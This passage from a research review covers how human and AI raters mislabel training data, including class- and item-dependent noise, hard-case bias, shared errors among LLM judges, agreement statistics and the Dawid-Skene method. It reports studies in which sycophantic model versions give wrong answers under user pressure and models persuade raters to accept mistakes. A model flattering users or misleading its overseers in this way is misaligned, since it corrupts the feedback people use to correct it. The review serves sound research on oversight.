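Their results on real photographs were less dramatic. With 40% of labels wrong and each class confused with two others, one method, MixUp, reached 86% accuracy when errors depended only on the class and 78% when they depended on the image. With 60% wrong and each class confused with only one other, the order reversed, and accuracy was 12% with class-dependent errors and 42% with image-dependent ones. At that rate, class-dependent errors make the wrong label more likely than the right one on every image, while image-dependent errors leave the right label more likely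 on some images.

Zhu and colleagues' theory favours ignoring the noise, but it describes a learner that finds the best rule in a suitable family, and a large neural network may memorise wrong labels instead. They therefore took a network that had already learned to represent images without labels, and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. With half the labels wrong, this classifier reached 99.1% on ten classes of photographs under uniform errors, but 74.7% under artificial item-dependent errors. At 30% wrong, the two figures were 99.1% and 98.2%. (On human labels that were 40% wrong, it reached 95.7%, and Zhu and colleagues estimated that at most 4% of images had no signal.)

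Other algorithms can also tolerate noise that varies by item. In *Classification with imperfect training labels*, Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018) found conditions under which two standard methods, nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines, keep their usual rate of learning. Nearest-neighbour classifiers copy the most common label among similar items, and support vector machines look for a boundary with a wide gap on either side. In some cases imperfect labels even improved the results, which is possible when the signal strength exceeds 1. But Zhu and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes the best rule for the given labels is also the best rule for the true ones, so it excludes the items that cause irreducible error.

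### When raters get worse as items get harder

In a hypothetical task with two possible labels, items have four levels of difficulty, on which raters are right 95%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. An item's features determine its true label, and every recognisable kind of item within a level has the same error rate. An ideal learner with unlimited data can follow a different rule for each kind of item.

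| Rater's accuracy | Relative signal strength | Ideal learner's accuracy | Labels needed for a 95% chance that the majority is right, for one kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 100% | 1 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 100% | about 65 |
| 50% | 0 | Not determined by the labels | No number is enough |
| 40% | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |

When raters are right 60% of the time, the learner still improves on them, as it does at 95%, but it needs far more labels. When they are right only 40% of the time, the learner does worse than they do and is always wrong. A small drop in the raters' accuracy, from just above one half to just below, therefore makes a very large difference to the model's accuracy.

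At the 50% level, the labels are split evenly between right and wrong answers, so the model's answers depend on what it learned from other items. Suppose the items are sums, which get longer at each level. If the model applies the arithmetic it learned from short sums, it will be right on these too. If it treats them like the still longer sums, where the raters' usual answer is wrong, it will be wrong on all of them. With equal numbers of items at each level, the raters' overall accuracy is about 61%. The model's is 75% if it is right on the 50% items, 50% if it is wrong on them and 62.5% if it guesses. Applying the right rule to these items relies on an assumption about how easy and hard items are related, and the 50% labels provide no evidence for it.

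A less flexible learner could do better. If it must choose between the correct rule for all four levels and the opposite rule for all four, it picks the correct one, because that rule agrees with about 61% of the labels and the opposite with 39%. It then gets every item right, including those that raters usually get wrong. A pretrained model's existing representations may restrict its choices in a similar way.

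Average accuracy at each level can also hide differences in how errors are spread across kinds of item. If raters are 60% accurate because they are always wrong on 40% of the kinds of item, the ideal learner does no better than the raters, as with the consistent rater. But raters who average 40% might be 80% accurate on half the kinds of item and always wrong on the other half, and the learner would then get half the kinds right.

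### How hard items can spoil easy ones

A learner that must apply one rule to many items can carry correct answers from easy items to hard ones, but it can also carry mistakes from hard items to easy ones. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) analysed this problem, which they call hard case bias, in *Learning with Annotation Noise*. They assume that all raters agree on easy items and that each rater labels hard items by tossing a coin, which may be biased. They measure the effect as the share of easy test items that the trained model gets wrong because of hard items in its training data.

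Suppose a learner separates positive from negative items with a single straight boundary, choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest training labels. Of 10,000 training items, 1,500 are hard and have labels assigned by a fair coin. In the worst arrangement, the hard items form a band on the positive side of the correct boundary, with a few easy positive items between the boundary and the band. By chance, the negative labels in the band might outnumber the positive ones by about 77 (two standard deviations). If there are fewer than 77 easy items in between, moving the boundary to the far side of the band reduces total disagreements. The learner then gets all of those easy items wrong, which is up to about 1% of all easy items.

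This damage shrinks as the dataset grows, because the proportions of right and wrong labels among the randomly labelled items get closer to equal. With a million items, the same calculation gives about 0.1%. But if raters give the wrong label to 60% of the hard items, wrong labels outnumber right ones by about 300 in the original dataset, and the gap grows in proportion to the data. The boundary could then misclassify up to about 3.5% of the easy items, however many labels the developer collects. A more flexible learner with enough data could avoid this by fitting the band of hard items separately.

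Finding the boundary that disagrees with the fewest labels takes too much computation on large datasets, so developers use faster algorithms. These can be less accurate, even when the label error rate is below one half on every item. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) studies a boundary that moves slowly. With unlimited computation, the model's error could scale with the square root of the rate of drift, but with efficient algorithms it scales with the cube root, which is larger when drift is slow.

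Beigman and Beigman Klebanov showed that the choice of algorithm also matters for hard items. The voted perceptron, then widely used in language processing, goes through the training items one at a time and moves its boundary whenever it gets one wrong. To classify a new item, it takes a vote among all the boundaries it has used. It copes well with random errors. But suppose the hard items lie far out on the positive side, again with labels from a fair coin:

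- When a hard item has a positive label, the algorithm already agrees with it, so the boundary stays put.
- When a hard item has a negative label, the algorithm counts a mistake and moves the boundary a long way towards it.
- Easy positive items that are now on the wrong side pull the boundary back, until another hard item moves it out again.

The hard items' labels are fair coin flips, but only one outcome moves the boundary. In a simplified version where the boundary can shift but not turn, it spends at least two thirds of its time well away from the correct position. The vote therefore misclassifies some easy positive items, and the share it misclassifies stays the same however large the dataset is. A learner that only counted disagreements would not have this problem, because it would count distant and nearby mistakes equally, and the hard items' labels would roughly cancel.

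Beigman Klebanov and Beigman later tested the effect on real judgements in *Difficult Cases* (2014). They had 20 people decide whether words in ten texts were related in meaning to earlier words, and called an item easy if at least 17 people gave one answer or at least 18 gave the other. They then trained a linear classifier on different parts of the data, using two measures of relatedness as features.

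| Training data | Accuracy on easy items | Accuracy on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items only | 78.1% | 64.3% |
| Easy and hard items | 76.4% | 65.4% |
| Hard items only | 62.0% | 62.6% |

Adding hard items to the training data reduced accuracy on easy items by less than two percentage points. The classifier trained only on easy items also did better on hard items than the one trained only on hard items, which is some evidence that a rule learned from easy items can carry over to hard ones when the labels on the hard ones are weak.

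Beigman Klebanov and Beigman traced part of the damage to rare word senses. One of the two measures, which used a dictionary, linked "deck" to "buy" because a deck can be a packet of illegal drugs and to buy someone can mean to bribe them. Most raters saw no connection in a text about an observation deck. After training on such cases, the classifier relied less on the dictionary, which made it more likely to miss real links like the one between "stall" and "market". It found 42% of the related easy words, down from 53%. The raters were probably right about "deck", so even correctly labeled hard items can mislead a model if the features don't distinguish them from easy items that need a different answer.

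The hard items in this experiment were spread across the data, and the researchers call the distant cluster in their earlier proof "arguably unlikely". *Identifying Semantically Difficult Samples to Improve Text Classification* (2023) found a larger effect, in which removing difficult training items improved classifiers by about 9%. Some of those items may have been mislabeled, so the gain could come from cleaner data as well as from less spillover.

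## Are the errors of human raters random?

Human raters make both random and systematic errors. People who label photographs make unpredictable slips, but they also tend to mislabel certain images in the same way. When people judge an AI model's answers, the answer itself can also persuade them of something false.

### Three workers for each photograph

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected human labels for images that already had true labels. They paid three workers per image to sort the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the small photographs that Rolnick and colleagues also used, into ten classes. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10N.

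Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and the majority label was wrong for 9% of images. Where all three workers disagreed, Wei and colleagues picked one of their labels at random. If the workers' mistakes had been independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong classes, the majority label would have been wrong for only about 6% of images. All three workers also chose the same wrong label for about 240 images, compared with about three expected under those assumptions.

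Some classes, such as trucks and cars, are easy to confuse, which could explain part of the excess. These errors might still depend only on the true class, with every truck equally likely to be labeled "automobile". To check, Wei and colleagues sorted the images in each true class into five groups of similar images and measured how often workers gave each wrong label within each group. They compared these rates with those for artificial labels that had the same overall confusion rates but did not depend on the image. The human and artificial rates differed by far more than chance would explain (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶). The test reused the same labels ten times with slightly altered images, so the exact p-value means little, but only a very large correction would reverse the result.

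The difference also affected what networks learned. The table shows their accuracy on clean test images after ordinary training. With no wrong labels, the network reached 92.9%.

| Labels used for training | Share of labels wrong | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per image | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
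| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

Across the five versions of the labels that Wei and colleagues tried, human errors lowered the network's accuracy by 4.35 to 9.00 percentage points more than artificial errors did. The network trained on the majority labels was less accurate than those labels, 91% of which were right.

The accuracy gap between human and artificial errors depends on the training method, though. ELR, a method that holds a network close to its own early predictions, did 0.5 to 1.6 points better with human errors. With another method, DivideMix, the gap was never more than half a point, and accuracy reached 92.6% even on the worst set of labels. So a good method can recover the right answer despite most of the human errors in CIFAR-10N. The gap was also small on CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes and one worker per image. About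 40% of its labels were wrong, but ordinary training lost only 1.2 points more to human errors than to artificial ones, and several other methods did slightly better with the human errors.

Wei and colleagues noticed that networks fitted wrong human labels more readily than wrong artificial ones. They suggested that people mislabel images that are misleading or ambiguous. If so, a network might learn the mistakes as a pattern, without having to memorise individual images. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, examined this by training 1,500 networks, each with a random selection of labels left out. They gave each label a memorisation score:

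score = chance that a network predicts the label if it trained on that item − chance if it did not

A mistake that follows a pattern should get a low score, because the network would learn it from similar images anyway. Lim and colleagues therefore expected low scores for the human mistakes, but low scores were more common among the artificial ones, because a score is also low when a network never learns the label, and this often happened with artificial errors. Networks predicted more of the human mistakes than of the artificial ones whether or not they had trained on them. Some of these human mistakes formed tight clusters of similar images, such as deer that workers had labelled "horse". Some human errors therefore seem to follow a pattern, but networks still had to memorise many of the others one by one.

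### When the model's answer causes the mistake

A worker who mistakes a deer for a horse would do so regardless of which model was later trained on the label. But when raters judge a model's own answer, the model can cause their error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied how well people can tell that a model is wrong about a subject they don't know, in *Confirmation Bias*. The questions each had two possible answers and covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

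The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), describes a first experiment in which 192 people answered four questions each. They gave an initial answer, questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked and then answered again. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

| | Accuracy |
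|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, where the model's direct answer was right | about 82% |
| Participants afterwards, where the model's direct answer was wrong | about 38% |
| Participants afterwards, all questions | 71% |
| Model alone | 75% |

On the questions that the model got wrong, only 38% of participants' final answers were correct, which is worse than a coin toss. Even that figure overstates how well they did, because in 20 of the 72 cases where they were right, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation and argued for it. Raters like these would label most of the model's mistakes as correct.

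Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it did not clearly help overall.

The main experiment gave people more time and access to other sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants:

- estimated the probability that each answer was correct;
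- read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and revised their estimate;
- researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate.

Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 questions and wrong on 12. Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check the answer. The list didn't help. Participants who had it scored 73%, those without it scored 74%, and anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 75%.

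In both groups, online research made people more confident in the model's answer, even when the answer was wrong. If people weigh what they find correctly, research should on average lower their confidence in wrong answers, even if they start out reasonably trusting a source that is usually right. Participants seem to have taken finding no contradictory evidence as support for the answer. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Confidence in wrong answers rose even among a later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

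Another ten people answered the same questions using web searches but no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for people who saw the model's answer without the list. Two of the ten outscored all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people is a small group, but this is what we would expect if seeing the model's answer led people to make the same mistakes as each other.

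### Four sources of patterned error

Raters can make systematic errors because they lack knowledge, have too little time, are affected by a cognitive bias or hold a false belief that many people share. These causes need different remedies. More time won't help a rater who doesn't know the relevant rule, and a second opinion won't help if the second person has the same false belief.

Errors from **missing knowledge** are the most clearly measured. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted several kinds of mistake.

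| What the rater had to recognise | Raters who got it right |
|---|---|
| A misspelt figure, such as one with two digits confused | 82% |
| A figure taken from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules in the instructions | 31% |
| A correct figure that required specialist knowledge to confirm | 21% |

The last row comes from a single table, so the exact percentage may not apply to other specialist questions. But as the items became harder, accuracy fell well below 50% instead of just approaching it, and a model trained on labels that are mostly wrong learns the wrong answer.

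Experts miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

Errors can also cluster on certain items when the tasks are easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), four people attempted each of 315 short tasks with pen and paper, and 80.3% of their answers were right. If mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every task, all four people would have been right on about 42% of the tasks. The actual figure was 50.5%, so the mistakes were concentrated on fewer tasks. This doesn't show that people gave the same wrong answer, and unclear wording may have caused some of the clustering.

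The effect of **limited time** is harder to isolate. Beck and colleagues made half their participants type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. The extra work made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more real errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy barely changed (68% with the extra work and 66% without), so the extra work changed the direction of the mistakes more than their number. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy, although slower raters did somewhat better once the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other differences. Since participants chose their own pace, neither result shows what a strict time limit would do.

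Recchia and colleagues measured cognitive bias when they found that confidence in wrong answers rose after research. Beck and colleagues found that people with favourable attitudes towards AI missed more of the planted errors than sceptics did, even though each figure was either right or wrong. It made no difference whether the first three figures participants saw were all correct or all incorrect, so their trust in AI seems to have been there before the task began. A bonus for the most accurate raters didn't help.

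**Widely held false beliefs** are the hardest to measure, because a researcher has to establish what raters believe as well as what is true. The nearest example is in CIFAR-100N, where the most common human label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Workers used the label "streetcar" only about 200 times, although the dataset contains 500 streetcars. Many workers may have had a mistaken idea of what a shrew or a streetcar looks like, but they may also have been unfamiliar with the words or unable to make out such small pictures.

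### What sways people when they compare answers

Preference ratings usually have no answer key, so researchers look for features that predict a rating but have little to do with quality. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to chatbot answers in late 2023. They compared answers to the same question and adjusted for which model wrote each one. Answers that were one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.7 points for a similar increase in relevance to the question. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusals and disclaimers with scores 2.1 points lower.

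These are associations, and longer answers may be better because they contain more information. People also rated longer answers as more factual, which could be a mistake or a fair judgement. Taste probably explains some of the effect, since people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to change one feature at a time by using a language model to make answers longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or fuller of jargon, while keeping the content otherwise similar. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. On average, these features made people slightly less likely to choose an answer, and they chose the flattering version only about half the time. Reward models relied on the features more than people did, though they largely agreed with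 people about structure.

The data used to train those reward models favored structured answers more clearly. When only one of two answers had a list or similar structure, human raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, a structured answer may also be better in other ways, and a model that learns from the ratings can't easily separate the effect of structure from the effect of those other qualities.

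Evidence on whether raters favor answers that agree with them is mixed. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers, which affirm the user's views and actions, 9% higher in quality than other answers. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

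*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model that differed only in their instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, accuracy was 82% for a version told to put accuracy first, 60% for the default and 9% for a strongly sycophantic version. Nearly 400 people then each used one version to discuss policy questions or improve an email. They found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the rest, but rated the two sycophantic versions no higher than the default.

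People may therefore punish disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. That would also explain the even split in Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs, if the plainer answers seldom contradicted the reader. However, Naveed and Fain's comparison may understate how much people like agreement, because the default model already sided with the user's stated view 72% of the time on one set of questions.

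Confident answers can also mislead raters. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hosking and colleagues, in which people judged assertive answers to be more factual than they were. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which could hide factual mistakes.

Preferences also contain a good deal of random error. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. We would see this rate if everyone had a stable preference and each judgement matched it 80% of the time. Where the original preference was slight, people picked the same answer only 59% of the time, not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

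### When a "wrong" label is not a mistake

Some apparent errors come from the official labels. In CIFAR-100, photographs of a man holding a flatfish have the official label "flatfish". Workers tended to label them "man", which Wei and colleagues counted as an error even though both labels describe the picture. Lim and colleagues thought some of the deer in the cluster labelled "horse" looked more like moose, so both "deer" and "horse" may have been wrong.

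Whether a preference label is wrong depends on what it is supposed to measure. Suppose a rater picks the answer with bullet points because it is easier to read. That is an error if the label should show which answer is more accurate, but not if it should show which one people like. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, says that many effects of style and length reflect how people judge rather than errors in labelling.

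Raters may also interpret the same question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Each might rate consistently, so checking each person's consistency wouldn't reveal the difference. Other raters have no real opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever catches their attention.

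Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from two datasets of human ratings. This reversed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would tend to cancel out in the averages, so they conclude that the inconsistency pushes ratings in a particular direction. But the inconsistent raters may also have held different views from the others, in which case removing them would discard real opinions along with the errors.

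## Can agreement between raters reveal the errors they share?

Developers who can't check labels against the truth often have several raters judge the same items and treat agreement as a sign that the labels are right. This works for random errors, which seldom coincide, but not for shared errors, because raters who all make the same mistake agree as much as raters who are all correct.

### When a majority is better than its members

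If nine raters are each right 80% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority label is right about 98% of the time, because at least five of them must err on the same item for the majority to be wrong.

By the same arithmetic, collecting more ratings makes the majority label less likely to be right on hard items that raters get right less than half the time. At 45% accuracy, the majority of nine raters is right only about 38% of the time, and the majority of 99 about 16%. Both results follow from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785.

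Now suppose that nine raters are still right 80% of the time but share half of their mistakes. On one item in ten, all nine make the same mistake, and on the others they err independently. The majority is then right about 90% of the time instead of 98%. Adding raters can't raise it above 90%, because the new raters would make the same mistake on that tenth of the items.

### How many votes nine raters are worth

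For numerical ratings, a short formula describes the effect. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ², a measure of how widely it is spread, and any two raters' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The error in the average of n ratings then has variance

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/n

The second term shrinks as raters are added, but the first stays at rσ². Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the number of independent raters whose average would vary equally little:

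effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of raters | Effective votes, r = 0 | Effective votes, r = 0.1 | Effective votes, r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| Upper limit | None | 10 | 2.5 |

The formula also applies to right-or-wrong judgements if each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. The nine raters who share half of their mistakes have a correlation of 0.44, which gives them about two effective votes.

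Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found almost the same figure for nine language models released in 2024 and 2025 by seven developers. Each model classified 1,000 sentence pairs by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it differed from the most common label. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes.

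The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation where the models kept their individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right about 94% of the time. All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 29 of these, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that this rate would have been about 0.02% if the errors had been independent. Agreement was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63% of the pairs on which the models disagreed.

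Using models from different developers helped very little. Errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer, and the three most correlated pairs were all models from different developers. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. On two similar datasets, the panel had 2.35 and 2.48 effective votes, and the best single model beat the majority vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though identifying the best model requires true labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) likewise found that a jury of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge.

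Kohli's figure depends on treating the human majority as correct. If most people misread a pair of sentences in the same way and all nine models read it correctly, the calculation counts the models' answers as a shared mistake. Kohli estimates that panels of ten people have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but the comparison favours people because they also set the standard. The simulation has a similar weakness. It allowed for some pairs being harder than others, but measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, so it would miss pairs that are hard only for language models.

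Effective votes are also easy to mistake for a measure of accuracy. Nine independent raters who are right 45% of the time have nine effective votes, and their majority is usually wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a real contrast of this kind when models had to pick the better of two answers:

| Panel | Effective votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
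| Five small open models, each used with two different prompts | 3.75 | 60% |
| Three leading models from different developers | 1.41 | 93% |

The three leading models made few mistakes, but they tended to make them together. (The first panel's accuracy is a little understated, because it has an even number of votes and ties count as wrong.)

In another test, Hossain and colleagues kept every vote of the first panel but reversed up to a fifth of the reference labels, so that the majority counted as wrong more often. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel looked more independent as its majority became less reliable.

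### High agreement on wrong labels

Effective votes can't replace true labels, because we need true labels to calculate the correlation between errors. Without them, researchers usually report an agreement score such as Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they assigned labels without looking at the items but each used every label as often as before. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus*, a review of agreement scores, that these scores measure whether raters are consistent, not whether they are right, and that biased instructions can produce high agreement.

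The scan example shows how misleading agreement between raters can be. Suppose half the scans at every clinic show disease. One developer hires two careless raters, who each mislabel a random fifth of the scans. Another hires two raters who both use the form with the reversed tick-boxes.

| | Two careless raters | Two raters with the reversed form |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 80% |
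| Agreement | 68% | 100% |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 1 |
| Accuracy of an ideal model trained on the labels | 100% | 80% |

A developer who chose the dataset with the higher kappa would get the worse model.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. If every item has one true label, at least one rater is wrong whenever two raters differ, so their error rates must add up to at least their rate of disagreement. The careless raters disagree on 32% of scans, so their average error rate is at least 16% (it is actually 20%). Agreement sets no maximum, since two raters who always agree could be wrong about every item.

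### A simulation of the 0.8 rule

Researchers in language processing long treated a kappa of 0.8 as proof of good data and 0.67 as tolerable. Reidsma and Carletta traced this rule to a 1980 comment by Klaus Krippendorff, an expert on content analysis. He was writing about correlations between hand-coded variables, not about training data, and his rule applied only if the disagreement was random.

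The simulation described earlier tested whether the rule was safe for machine learning. Each artificial item had one feature with five possible values and one of five roughly equally common labels. Reidsma and Carletta varied the strength of the link between feature and label in eight steps. They made 200 versions of the labels, with kappa ranging from 0 to 1. The simulated rater either made random mistakes or overused the rarest label.

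Random mistakes made the network's accuracy against the corrupted labels too low, most of all when the feature predicted the label well.

Overuse of a label could make this measured accuracy too high, depending on kappa and on the strength of the link.

| Link between feature and label | Kappa below which measured accuracy was too high |
|---|---|
| Very strong | About 0.55 |
| Moderate or strong | In the range then considered tolerable |
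| Weak | Could be above 0.8 |

No single agreement threshold is safe, because the danger depends on how well the features predict the true label, which developers don't know in advance. Changing the dataset's size or using a different agreement score made little difference. The simulation covered only one kind of patterned error, but it is a realistic one. When people label conversations, for example, "Yeah" can mean "I agree" or just "I'm listening", and a rater may habitually choose one meaning.

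Reidsma and Carletta recommend taking only the items on which two raters differ and testing whether one rater's label helps predict the other's. For example, if one rater labels conversations correctly and the other often marks rhetorical questions as yes/no questions, their disagreements will tend to pair "rhetorical" from the first with "yes/no" from the second, and a model could learn that pattern.

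A correlation is a warning, but its absence proves little, because there may be too few items with two different labels to reveal a pattern. The test also has to account for the two labels always differing on these items. It is useless when there are only two possible labels, because one rater's label then determines the other's. It also leaves out every item on which the raters agree, including those on which they make the same mistake.

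### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use agreement between raters to estimate each rater's error rates on patient records for which nobody knew the true answers. Their model is still widely used to combine labels from many raters.

The model gives each rater a table, called a confusion matrix, with the chance of each given label for each true label. It assumes that once the true label is known, one rater's label provides no further information about another's. The chance of any combination of labels from M raters is then

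sum over true labels k of: P(k) × P(label 1 | k) × … × P(label M | k)

The computer starts with an estimate of the true labels, such as the majority vote, and uses it to estimate each rater's error rates. It then re-estimates the labels, giving more weight to the raters who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose there are two labels, and each rater is equally accurate on both. Two raters with accuracies a and b agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at a rate of ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging gives

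2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

Three raters form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Suppose A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, where a is A's accuracy, so A is right 90% of the time. By the same method, B is right 80% of the time and C 70%.

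The equations have a second solution, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30% and every true label is reversed. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the same point about a more general version of the model. To choose between the solutions, we have to assume, for example, that the raters are right more often than not.

The method fails when raters share errors, even if that assumption holds. Suppose A, B and C are each right 80% of the time. A and B make the same mistakes, and C's mistakes are independent of theirs. A and B then always agree, and each agrees with C on 68% of items.

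| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 68% |

The method treats A's and B's labels as the truth and ignores C, who is just as accurate. If the two classes are equally common, the estimates also fit the ratings perfectly, so a check of the model's fit would find nothing wrong.

Raters can make the same errors without copying each other. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) describes people classifying speeches as for or against immigration. If they count a speech as "for" only when the speaker both values immigrants and favours looser rules, and the researcher's definition is broader, they will all wrongly reject the same speeches.

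On Kohli's main dataset, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On one of Kohli's other datasets, it was right slightly more often than the majority vote (89.5% compared with 88.7%).

### One set of ratings, two possible truths

A better statistical method can't solve this problem, because raters who share a mistake can give exactly the same ratings they would give if they were right and the truth were different. Suppose three people have read the same guidebook to a town and mark four statements about the town as true or false.

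| Statement | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Truth if the guidebook is right | Truth if it is wrong about the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mill burned down in 1911 | True | True | True | True | True |
| The school is older than the station | True | False | True | True | True |
| The river once carried barges | False | False | False | False | False |
| The bridge is older than the church | True | True | True | True | False |

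If the guidebook is right, raters 1 and 3 have made no mistakes and rater 2 has made one. If it is wrong about the bridge, each rater has made one more. In both cases, raters 1 and 3 agree on all four statements, and rater 2 agrees with each of them on three. Because the ratings are identical, any method that uses only the ratings must give the same answer in both cases. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the ratings, such as a few trusted labels.

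Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, proves the general result by writing each rating as the truth, plus an error that all the raters share, plus an error of the rater's own. Subtracting one rating from another removes the first two parts:

(truth + shared error + own error 1) − (truth + shared error + own error 2) = own error 1 − own error 2

Shared errors also cancel out in yes-or-no labels, where an error flips the answer, so rates of disagreement and unanimity depend only on the raters' individual errors. Kappa can change when a shared error alters how common each label is, but it can't show whether the labels moved towards the truth or away from it. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make a similar point about numerical ratings from several weak supervisors, which all stay the same if the truth is raised and every supervisor's error is lowered by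 the same amount.

Gun also measured the problem in practice by having four language models search 15,600 annual company reports for numerical limits set by lenders, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. All four read the same extracts and followed the same rules. When Gun changed one rule so that loan contracts attached to a report also counted, the share of reports in which each model found a limit rose by 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points. Disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points, so anyone tracking only disagreement would hardly have noticed that the data had changed.

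Two other language models then read a sample of the reports in full. Gun estimates from their answers that about 5% of the reports in which all four models had found no limit contained one. All 16 misses in the main sample came from rules that the four models shared, such as which passages they received. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to the same data estimated the chance of a limit in a report where all four had found none at below one in 10,000.

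The 5% figure is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 9.2%) and depends on what counts as a limit, falling to about 1% under a narrower definition. The two checking models could also share errors. As a small test, Gun labelled 40 passages by hand. Both models had reached a clear answer on 30 of these, and the hand labels matched the models on 24 of the 30.

Pairs of models both reported a limit more often than the fitted model predicted, which suggests that their errors were not independent. Ratings can reveal dependence in this way when raters share only some of their errors, but a poor fit doesn't show which labels are wrong or how many there are.

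### Shared mistakes that contradict each other

Ratings can prove that raters share an error if the items are logically related. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as one claim that 61 is less than 72 and another that it is greater. A rater who accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two raters accept both, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true.

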